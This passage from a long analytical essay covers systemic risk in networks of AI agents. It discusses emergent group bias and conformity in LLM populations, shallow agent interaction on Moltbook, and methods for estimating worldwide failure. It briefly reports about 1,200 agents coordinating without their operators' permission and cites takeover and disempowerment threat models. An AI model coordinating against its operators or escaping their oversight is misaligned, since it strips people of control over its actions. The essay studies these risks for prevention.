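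Leaded petrol is a closer precedent, because it harmed the brains of millions of people without their knowledge. But it acted over years and affected some people much more than others. No one has been able to change the judgement of a human group's members in the same way, on the same day, without telling them.

### A bias that no agent shows alone

Groups of AI agents can settle on a preference that none of them shows when tested alone. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), which used the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions arise.

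In each turn, a program picked two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. An agent had a record of its own last five turns but no information that it belonged to a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

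Every model's groups agreed on a single letter, three of the four models within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. But some letters won much more often than others, even though all ten were equally good.

To find out why, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier turns chose each about equally often, but groups tended to settle on M. Among Llama 3.1 agents, this preference began to appear in the third turn, when they chose M 56.3% of the time, compared with 50.8% in the first turn and 48.7% in the second.

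The difference came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. If an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, although the two rates would have been equal for an unbiased agent. Agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched, so a small early advantage for M grew as more agents encountered it.

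Each agent therefore had the bias from the start, in its reactions to certain memories. Testing agents without memories couldn't reveal it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established letter by adding agents that always played the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from 48-agent groups, where 2% is a single agent. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

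### How far the result holds

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may have learned about such games from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. They also argued that the experiment's code favours whichever letter has just matched, which makes agreement unsurprising.

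Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models responded as if they were playing against one opponent. If agents had stuck with their first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group might never have agreed. The reply also pointed out that knowing the game doesn't explain why groups settle on M rather than Q. The data leakage objection weakens the claim that agents invent conventions by themselves, but not the evidence for the bias.

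The size of a group can also affect what its agents agree on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on pairs of words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create one where there was none. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. Above a certain size, all groups that agreed chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another, so people may learn little about a network of millions from a test with a few dozen agents.

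Groups can even hold a view that most of their members would reject if they started from an even split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents how many others held each of two opinions and asked them to choose. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted most of the results well:

chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × {1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]}

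Here m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, h is the agent's own leaning, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. When 90% of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. A large group in this position stays stuck, with about 96% of its members holding the second opinion even though they lean towards the first. With the same β, the group would escape only if agents in an evenly split group chose the first opinion more than about 74% of the time.

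Groups that ran on Google's Gemma 3 could become trapped on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. A temporary minority could also cause a lasting change. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after the agents were removed. They stress that small minorities can do this, but the newcomers made up 41% of the enlarged group. On renewable energy, even 225 temporary agents had no lasting effect on a group of 50.

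A group bias that no single agent has may still be predictable from tests of single agents. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked single agents whether they would share a political post if a given number of the accounts they followed had shared it. The answers predicted quite accurately how far posts would spread through simulated networks of 1,000 agents.

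The prediction worked only if it included the number of accounts an agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared the post 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov's *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) strictly defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual parts. The study's results don't fit that definition, though it used only one small model and four posts.

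### Schelling's checkerboard

People also produce group patterns that few of them want. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described a model with two kinds of residents on a checkerboard. Each resident has up to eight neighbours and moves to an empty square if too few of them are its own kind.

Suppose a resident wants at least three neighbours of her own kind and has exactly three. If one moves away, she leaves too. Others of her kind then lose a neighbour, and some of them may leave as well. In a typical run of the model, residents who want about a third of their neighbours to be like them end up with roughly 70%, though none of them wanted to live in a segregated district. The model shows that mild preferences can produce segregation, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed in real cities, where laws, lending practices and open prejudice also played a part.

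The parallel with Schelling's model isn't exact, because his pattern favours neither kind of resident, while the agents in the naming game favour a particular letter. Hemmatian and colleagues say that this bias has no human counterpart. But nobody can erase a person's memory and repeat a test 10,000 times, so a similar bias in human groups could easily have gone unnoticed. Flint Ashery and colleagues call for further tests with people. Until those are done, Schelling's model is reason enough to treat this failure as new only in degree.

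### Agreement before people have begun

Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that AI agents will settle questions before the people in their network have started to think about them. Suppose 24 agents need 30 exchanges each to reach agreement, and each exchange takes ten seconds. If they all work at the same time, they finish in five minutes, whereas a committee of 24 people would probably need much longer.

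If people join in only after the agents have settled on a polished proposal, they may see none of the alternatives that the agents dropped. Agents on Moltbook respond quickly. In Holtz's data, half of the posts that received a comment got the first one within 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments received no reply, so the data don't show that agents reach agreement quickly.

This problem is familiar in human groups. Party leaders often settle a vote in private before the debate, and other members arrive to find the decision already made. The failure is new only in degree, but the difference could matter a great deal. A member who learns of a private deal the night before a vote can still object, whereas agents can make and carry out a decision in five minutes, before anyone has time to object.

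### Actors with nothing to lose

An AI agent that approves a bad loan doesn't lose savings, a job or a reputation. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that groups of people and AI therefore separate those who act from those who are held responsible for the result. They say this separation has no counterpart in groups of only people or only AI. They also cite evidence that people become less honest when they act through an AI.

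Economists have long studied a similar problem called moral hazard, which arises when someone takes risks at another's expense. Before 2008, for example, many American mortgage brokers earned fees for loans they passed on to investors. If a borrower stopped paying, the investors bore most of the loss.

Unlike an AI agent, the brokers could still go to prison for fraud. But some people have had nothing to lose either, such as swindlers who planned to leave the country. Law and competition can also put pressure on the companies that build and use the agents. A lender that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to choose a careful agent, just as it has a reason to supervise its staff.

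This failure is new mostly in its scale. A bank has never had a whole department of loan officers with nothing at stake. Employees sometimes refuse an illegal order because they fear punishment, and a company that replaces them with AI agents loses that protection unless the agents' training makes them refuse too.

### Organisations that nobody planned

Agents that should work separately may start to work together. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without permission, according to the independent evaluator METR. The patchwork AGI hypothesis assumes that agents can combine their skills. It would be dangerous if they did so by forming an organisation that their operators never intended.

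Li traced six episodes on Moltbook in which agents appeared to do such things as found a religion or declare hostility towards humanity, and found that none clearly began with an agent acting on its own. To estimate how many agents acted on their own, he used the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, and a person who prompts it makes the intervals irregular. By this measure, 15% of the agents with enough posts to classify were acting on their own, and people influenced 55%. Irregular posting can have other causes, so these shares are rough.

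Most exchanges on Moltbook were also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. About 91% of authors never returned to the discussions they had started, and 65% of comments were unrelated to the post's argument. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Holtz found 19.7% in the first few days, when the network was much smaller.

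*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) likewise found an "illusion of sociality", with only 4.1% of links running in both directions. Yet it also reported that agents developed systems of government, economies and religions within five days. Li's findings give reason to doubt how much of this the agents did on their own.

Moltbook is good evidence that putting many agents in one place doesn't create a society. But the agents there had no task that required help from others, so it is weak evidence about whether agents can organise when they have a reason to cooperate. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) contrasts the platform with the agent incidents of 2026, in which agents faced a hard shared task and together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. The paper compares these agents to crowds that improvise rules during a disaster.

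Unplanned organisation among AI agents is new only in degree. Prisoners, smugglers and price-fixing companies have all organised against the wishes of those who were supposed to keep them apart. Agents can organise faster and on a larger scale, and operators who think of them as separate tools may not be looking for it.

### What copying changes

Two of the six failures have no counterpart in human groups, and both are possible because AI agents are software. The first is an update that changes every member's judgement at once. The second is copying, but only when someone exploits the ability to duplicate and reset a judge, since fake voters can swamp human groups too.

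The four that fail it have human precedents, so there is some experience of how often they happen and what helps against them, but they are not necessarily less dangerous. Expectations based on that experience may be too optimistic when the members are copies. In a group of people, one member's odd reaction to a mixed experience may cancel out another's, but 24 copies all lean towards M.

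## Whether a failure could become worldwide and lasting

Twenty-four copies that all lean the same way can mislead everyone who relies on them, but the harm may be small or end within days. Much more has to go wrong before a failure becomes worldwide and lasting. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Dependence: essential functions in most countries, such as payments, health care and food supply, come to depend on the same few AI systems.
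2. Reach: one trigger or one slow drift disables or misleads many of those systems.
3. Delay: the damage grows faster than people can detect and repair it.
4. Weak fallback: the remaining people, skills, tools and stocks can't restore the functions.

If all four hold for the same functions at the same time, the harm is worldwide and lasts at least until someone rebuilds the fallback. A country can train new pharmacists, for example, but that could take years. "Lasting" here therefore doesn't mean permanent.

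The premises also aren't independent. As dependence grows, people get less practice without AI, which can make delay and weak fallback more likely too.

### How well the premises hold

Some of the best evidence of dependence on a few AI providers comes from financial regulators. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified this dependence as a possible source of systemic risk. A parliamentary committee also heard evidence that British firms rely too heavily on a small number of providers.

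The best objection is that most people still don't use AI. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used it in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 28.8% across the Global North and 16.2% across the Global South. The North-South gap had grown by half a point since the previous quarter, when Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) put the shares at 27.5% and 15.4%.

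These figures measure use, which can differ greatly from dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as a user but could easily do without it. A farmer who has never used a chatbot may still depend on AI if he exports grain through a port that uses it to plan shipping. Uneven adoption protects the world for now, but use is rising in nearly every economy.

The evidence that a failure could become worldwide is stronger than the evidence that it could last, because even rival companies' models share many errors. Spiro's three models, for example, were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. *The AI Resilience Gap* adds that no firm can fully see how many others are exposed to the same widely used model.

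Competition between American and Chinese companies limits how far a failure could spread. China has more than 700 million users of generative AI, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), and Chinese developers are adapting their models to Chinese chips. Chinese models also took the top six places in a global usage ranking, although the ranking uses data from OpenRouter, a service popular with software developers, and so is weak evidence of what the average office uses. A fault in an American data centre would leave many of these models running, but competition gives much less protection against errors that American and Chinese models share.

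Delay in detecting a failure is most plausible when AI keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nothing sets off an alarm. But AI can also help find and repair faults. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that defenders can use it to find security holes, monitor networks and respond to attacks. This works best when success is easy to recognise, as when a server starts again. It is less reliable for finding false beliefs, because the AI system doing the search may have the same errors.

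The main support for weak fallback comes from *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015). The paper argues that societies in past crises could usually draw on money, materials and knowledge from places the crisis had barely touched. After the Second World War, for example, the United States still had its factories and could help rebuild western Europe. In a tightly connected world, fewer places would escape a major crisis. Reliance on AI may also weaken critical thinking and memory, according to Computer Weekly's coverage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

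The world's record of recovery is a strong objection to the idea that a worldwide failure would last. Covid reached nearly every country, and world output fell by about 3% in 2020 but passed its 2019 level in 2021. Researchers had vaccines within a year, partly because they could share data across borders. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that connections can speed up repair. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people learned to manage the hazards of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, although this doesn't show that institutions will adapt to AI in time. The record is also less reassuring about a failure of knowledge, because the scientists and officials who fought Covid could still do their jobs without AI.

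Of the four premises, reach has the most support and dependence is the furthest from being true today. A worldwide failure would therefore require a network that relies on AI more than the present one does.

### Thirty days without the leading models

If every leading model, American and Chinese, became unavailable for thirty days, people would notice within minutes, so the harm would depend mainly on how well they could work without AI.

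Suppose an insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day and can process up to 1,200 with AI. During the outage, unprocessed claims pile up. Afterwards, the office can clear up to 200 backlogged claims a day.

| Claims processed per day without AI | Backlog after 30 days | Days needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3,000 | 15 |
| 700 | 9,000 | 45 |
| 100 | 27,000 | 135 |

Weak fallback is the main factor in this case. An office that kept most of its skills and staff recovers in two weeks, while one that kept few of them needs more than four months. Some work can't wait at all, such as deciding what dose a patient needs tonight.

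The outage itself is the least plausible part. The outages of September 2026 ended within hours, and no known fault would stop competing companies in both countries for a month. Many organisations could also run older or smaller open models on their own computers. If such a long outage did happen, the harm would be worldwide, but most of it would probably be temporary, because the models would come back unchanged. The exceptions would be patient deaths and company bankruptcies during the outage.

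### One season of slightly wrong farming advice

Suppose that all the AI models recommend slightly too little fertiliser for one season, which cuts the harvest by 5% on every farm that follows the advice. The world's total harvest falls by 1% if those farms grow 20% of its food, and by 4% if they grow 80%. The loss grows in proportion to the share of food grown on farms that depend on the same advice.

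A loss of 4% would be serious but not obviously disastrous. The world's grain stocks cover roughly three to four months of use, although China holds a large share of them. The reaction to the loss could do more harm than the error itself. During the food crisis of 2007–08, several governments restricted exports, which drove prices up further for countries that import their food.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that a failure could spread quickly through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics. A specialist in food and water security told the researchers that farming is more resilient when it uses a variety of crops and techniques.

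A farmer would probably not notice the error, since weather can change a harvest by 15% from one year to the next. But researchers could detect it by comparing 400 fields where farmers had followed the advice with 400 similar fields where they hadn't. If yields vary by 15% from field to field, the comparison has a margin of error of about two percentage points, small enough to reveal a 5% loss. Researchers couldn't make this comparison if every farmer had followed the advice.

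Farmers who trust their own experience of the soil therefore avoid the loss, and everyone else can see from their fields that something is wrong. Most of the harm would end once farmers received better advice for the next season. Other mistakes could do more lasting harm. If the models had recommended spraying one fungicide too often, for example, resistant fungi could survive long after the advice was corrected.

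### Ten years of drifting policy advice

In the slowest failure, AI advisers in every country gradually come to agree on a mistaken policy, such as selling grain reserves because they are a waste of money. If a country starts with 16 weeks' supply and sells a tenth of what is left each year, it has less than six weeks' supply after ten years. Every annual budget shows a saving, and the harm appears only when harvests fail.

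The policy error in this example is dangerous mainly because it could go undiscovered for so long. People would notice an outage within minutes and a farming error probably within a year of the harvest. They might not discover the policy error until a severe food shortage, which could come long after the ten years are over. By then most countries would have sold their reserves and have little to lend one another.

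Complete agreement is hard to imagine, though. Governments often ignore their advisers, and the American and Chinese governments each have reasons to distrust policies the other favours. If even a few countries kept their reserves, the others could learn from their example and perhaps buy grain from them. People can also make the same policy mistakes without AI. Before 2008, for example, regulators in many countries relied heavily on banks' own estimates of their risks.

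Even so, this failure seems the most likely of the three to cause lasting harm. It doesn't require any system to break down, and the bad advice itself weakens the fallback.

### Crises that combine

Two problems can do more damage together than they would separately. Suppose a hospital has 100 spare beds. It can take 80 patients from other hospitals hit by a cyberattack, or 80 patients from an epidemic. If both happen in the same week, 60 patients have no bed.

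Researchers use the word "polycrisis" for crises that interact in this way. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that AI could cause many harms, and that these could worsen one another enough to cause a catastrophe even without an AI takeover. Bales expects these harms to interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality might cause unrest, and disinformation might stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. Emergencies also use up staff and money. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, for example, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. Wealthy people might not help much, because they could pay to avoid many of the harms.

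Bales describes three routes from there to catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting control over everyone else. People could slowly lose control to AI systems, much as in the argument about gradual disempowerment. Or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that it would otherwise have prevented.

Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, so he mostly leaves out AI's benefits and the defences it could strengthen. He also recognises that harms can offset one another, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. The paper gives good reasons to study harms together, but it can't show that they would outweigh the benefits.

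Synchronous failure is an older account of how crises combine. Homer-Dixon and colleagues blame three long-term trends: human activity is putting more pressure on nature, connections are becoming denser and faster, and technologies and institutions are becoming more alike. In their theory, pressure can build slowly until a society suddenly can't cope, which they call a "long fuse big bang". The run-down grain reserves would fit this pattern. Several pressures can also hit one society at once, as the two emergencies did at the hospital. The crisis then spreads from one system to another, such as from finance to food, in a "ramifying cascade".

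The theory predates the spread of language models, but a few models that everyone uses would strengthen the trends towards connection and sameness. Its main examples are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–09, which show how quickly trouble can spread between systems. The recovery from those crises, and later from Covid, is evidence against the claim that second chances are becoming rare.

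Sienicki and Sienicki ask for more detail than either theory provides. They argue that anyone who proposes a scenario should explain what starts it, how it spreads, why the safeguards fail and why people can't recover, with separate evidence for each step. The farming example would need an explanation like this:

| Step | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The models learn the wrong fertiliser rate from shared training data |
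| Path | Farming apps that use the models pass the advice to farmers |
| Failed safeguards | Developers' tests, local advisers and farmers' own trials all miss the error |
| Failed recovery | Grain stocks run out, and better advice doesn't restore the next harvest |

The first two steps are plausible, and the third is possible if most farmers and advisers depend on AI. The last is implausible for a small error in one season, so this scenario ends in a bad year rather than lasting collapse.

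This tests a particular scenario well, but it is a poor test of whether the world is safe, because a real crisis may follow a path that nobody wrote down in advance. In 2006, for example, few people could have described every step from risky American mortgages to a worldwide shortage of credit.

### Catastrophic and existential outcomes

A systemic failure may disrupt the whole world without killing many people. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) suggests a much higher threshold for a global catastrophe, roughly the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today. None of the three thought experiments would come close to this without further disasters, such as a war over food.

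An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes in being permanent. Bales follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three forms: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt civilisation. Gradual disempowerment could also be existential, but only if people could never regain control.

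The total risk therefore has two parts:

existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it causes a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Looking at only the chance of a catastrophe, or only the chance that a catastrophe is permanent, can be misleading. Suppose that 10 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that 2 of the 10 end in permanent loss. New safety measures then prevent 7 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the permanent ones, leaving 1 of each. The chance that a catastrophe is permanent has risen from 20% to 50%, although the measures have halved the number of futures that end in permanent loss.

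It is also very hard to show that a loss is permanent. After the western Roman Empire fell, no city in western Europe matched ancient Rome's population for more than a thousand years. Someone living in Rome in 800 might reasonably have thought that cities that large would never return. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that a claim of permanence has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains, as well as show that recovery hasn't happened by some date.

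People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what counts as an existential loss. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term because it requires a judgement about which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Suppose AI systems ran the world competently for ever, and people lived comfortably but could never change its direction. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this an existential outcome, but someone who cared mainly about comfort might not consider it a catastrophe.

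## How the likelihood can be estimated

Nobody has observed a worldwide, lasting failure of a network of people and AI, so every estimate of its likelihood has to combine evidence about smaller or different events with assumptions. Engineers, insurers, regulators and ecologists have each developed ways to do this for rare disasters in their own fields.

### Counting past failures

The simplest method is to count failures and divide by the length of the period observed. This works well for small outages. OpenAI's 23 incidents in February 2026 are enough to estimate roughly how many its customers should expect in a month. But there has been no worldwide failure in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, so the method would give a rate of zero, which is unreasonable.

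Statisticians instead ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If failures arrive at random, λ times a year on average, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so with 95% confidence

λ < 3 / T

When no failures have been observed, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly failure rate at about three divided by the number of years observed. For four years without a failure, the limit is 0.75 failures a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in any given year would be 53%, so the four-year record rules out very little. It would take 300 years without a failure to bring the limit down to 1% a year.

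The rule also applies only if the failure rate stays the same. In early 2023 hardly any hospital or port could have depended on a language model, so for most of the four years a failure could have done little harm. If only the past year resembles the present, the limit is three failures a year. The public internet has run for over thirty years without a lasting worldwide failure. Using that record would lower the limit to about 0.1 a year, but only if networks of people and AI fail no more often than the internet does.

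Losses can also be so uneven that a past average is misleading. Suppose every AI incident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that one costs more than x million dollars is 1/x^1.1. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, because very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The true average is $11 million, and half of it comes from the one in 2,000 incidents that cost over $1 billion. A company with records of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of having none that large. The average in its records would then be about $5.5 million, half the true figure.

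Extrapolating to a disaster is harder still. With 100 incidents, the estimate of the exponent has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the chance that an incident costs more than $100 billion could be anywhere from one in 32,000 to one in 3.2 million. If the exponent is 1 or less, the cost has no finite average, and the recorded average tends to keep rising as more incidents come in.

Insurers have reached a similar conclusion from practice. A report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance company Armilla, quoted in Asia Insurance Review, calls loss histories "unreliable indicators" of systemic risk from AI.

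### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers often estimate the likelihood of a disaster before one happens by working backwards from it. In a fault tree, they write down the disaster, then the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it, and calculate its probability from the probabilities of those failures. For example, a wrong dose might reach a patient only if three AI systems all fail: one that recommends doses, one that checks them and one that watches for bad reactions. If each system fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million.

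The beta-factor model, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, allows for shared causes. It assumes that a share β of each system's failures comes from something that disables all the systems at once. If each system fails with probability p, the chance that all three fail is

βp + [(1 − β) × p]³

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is one in a thousand and the second less than one in a million. The shared cause therefore accounts for nearly all the danger, and a fourth system barely helps:

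| Share of failures with a common cause | All of three systems fail | All of four systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 39% | 1 in 256 | 1 in 256 |

The last row is a rough guess for rival AI models. For rare failures, β is almost the same as the correlation between two systems' errors, and the nine models in Kohli's panel had an average correlation of 0.39. But those models were wrong on far more than 1% of questions, and researchers dispute how much of such a correlation comes from question difficulty. Reactor engineers can estimate β from decades of maintenance records, but nobody has comparable records for AI, and β may change whenever a provider releases a new model.

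A long chain of conditions can make a disaster look much less likely than it is. The argument for a worldwide and lasting failure has four premises: dependence, reach, delay and weak fallback. If each has a 10% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is 1 in 10,000. But if the first premise, dependence, holds, some of the others become more likely. If dependence has a 10% chance and each later premise has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 1.25%, which is 125 times as high.

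A fault tree contains only the causes somebody thought of. It usually treats each part as either working or broken, so it represents an outage much better than a model that gives slightly worse advice every year. Feedback loops, such as a model learning from its own errors, are hard to represent in a tree.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the language of failure analysis but deliberately assign no scores for how often each failure happens or how easily people would detect it, and they give no probability of extinction. They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but neither has an agreed unit of measurement. Their caution seems right, because a number for each step would make the analysis look more exact without adding any evidence.

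### How far a failure spreads

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Power engineers have used the same idea for blackouts. If each failure causes R others on average, and R is below one, the expected total from a single first failure is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. A cascade that starts with one failure then averages 10 failures in total if R is 0.9, and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above one, the cascade may keep growing until there are no members left to fail or somebody stops it.

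When R is close to one, a small error in R causes a large error in the expected total number of failures. Suppose researchers study 400 failures among AI agents and find that these failures directly caused 380 others. Their estimate of R is 380/400, or 0.95, which gives an expected total of 20. But the true R could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.05, and the expected total anywhere from 7 to no limit at all. To narrow the margin of error in R to 0.01, they would need to study about 36,000 failures.

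Cascades also vary widely in size, which the average does not show. If chance alone determines how many others each failure causes and R is 0.99, 37% of first failures cause no others. Only about one cascade in 60 reaches 1,000 failures, but these account for roughly three-quarters of all failures. Someone who watched 20 cascades would probably see none of the large ones and would think the network much safer than it is.

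R also depends on where a failure starts and how people respond. A fault at a provider with a billion users can reach more members in one step than a fault at a small company could in twenty. Operators may lower R by disconnecting the affected agents, or raise it by restarting them too soon.

Spread models do not cover common-cause failures. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers even though no computer passed the fault to another, so R was zero. Similarly, a low R among AI agents would not rule out widespread failure from an update that changes every copy of a model at once.

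### Stress tests and simulations

Regulators test banks by describing a bad year and asking each bank to calculate its losses. A test of the whole system needs at least one more round. If three banks all plan to survive by selling the same bonds, the price will fall further than any of them assumed, so they will have to calculate their losses again.

Britain's parliamentary Treasury Committee asked for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that such tests are valuable and said the Bank of England was analysing various ways AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and core financial markets. The Bank was also adding AI to its tests of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns. It was working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when they would herd and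 make a shock worse. That work might also explore whether giving the agents different goals would prevent herding.

The letter contains no results. The closest thing to a result came on 14 July, when the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the same committee that a stress exercise on a crash in AI share prices "did reduce UK growth" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He didn't say by how much, and the exercise was about the value of AI companies, not the behaviour of AI agents. Bailey also described agents that trade for banks as "more talk than actuality" so far, so there is little real behaviour to compare a simulation with.

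Gathering the data can be as useful as applying the shock. For a separate exercise on private lending, the Bank persuaded all the major firms to share their exposures voluntarily, and it published findings from the data before testing the effects of a shock. Randall Kroszner, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, called this kind of exercise an important first step but said some data were still missing. Anyone running a comparable exercise for AI would have to ask hospitals, ports and banks which models they rely on, including those inside products they buy.

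A stress test estimates how bad a chosen scenario would be, not how likely that scenario is. Firms also learn what the test requires. Kroszner told MPs that most banks now pass and know how to do so. Their passing is evidence that they could withstand the tested scenarios, but weaker evidence that they could withstand others.

A simulation can produce frequencies, but only for the simulated world. If it runs 10,000 times without a collapse, the rule of three puts the chance of a collapse below 0.03% per run. That limit might not hold in the real world if real agents behaved differently or managed more money than the programmers assumed, and Kohli had to make such assumptions for his simulated market. Bailey said that more powerful models replace the leading ones after only two or three months, so a simulation that takes a year to build may also describe agents that few people still use.

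### How insurers add up shared exposure

An insurer has to estimate the chance that many customers will claim at once. Suppose it has sold 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million if an AI system fails, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and it will pay more than $20 million in a year only about once in 600 years.

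Now suppose 400 of those customers use the same model, and a tenth of their claims would come from a fault that hits all 400 at once. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million in an average year. But once in 1,000 years, on average, the shared fault alone costs it $400 million. A premium based on the average loss would be the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case.

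Insurers can limit their losses from a storm by not covering too many houses in one place. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* explains that this is harder with AI because a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, without the clear boundary a storm has.

In late November 2026 the insurer Zurich released *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report it had written with the University of St. Gallen. The report distinguishes concentration, where companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways. An insurer can in principle find concentration by asking customers to name their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers. There is no such list for correlation, and according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren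 KI-Risiken* (2026), it may come to light only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies.

The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes them roughly as follows:

| | Causes fairly clear | Causes or liability unclear |
|---|---|---|
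| Losses stay limited | Existing insurance can in principle cover them | Hard-to-understand errors, such as those with no clear decision path |
| Losses can spread widely | One identifiable cause affects many companies | Systemic losses whose size and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance |

A worldwide failure through shared errors would belong in the bottom right corner, where an insurer's usual calculations are least useful. The zones don't help estimate likelihood because they have no probabilities attached. The research consisted of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the research didn't measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Zurich also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells insurance and advice on risk. The distinction between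 concentration and correlation is still useful, because a customer who buys from three suppliers may have reduced concentration without reducing correlation.

### Asking experts

When there are no data, researchers can ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For a recent Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

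The study covered 24 types of AI risk. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected harm:

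| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% interval for the average | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
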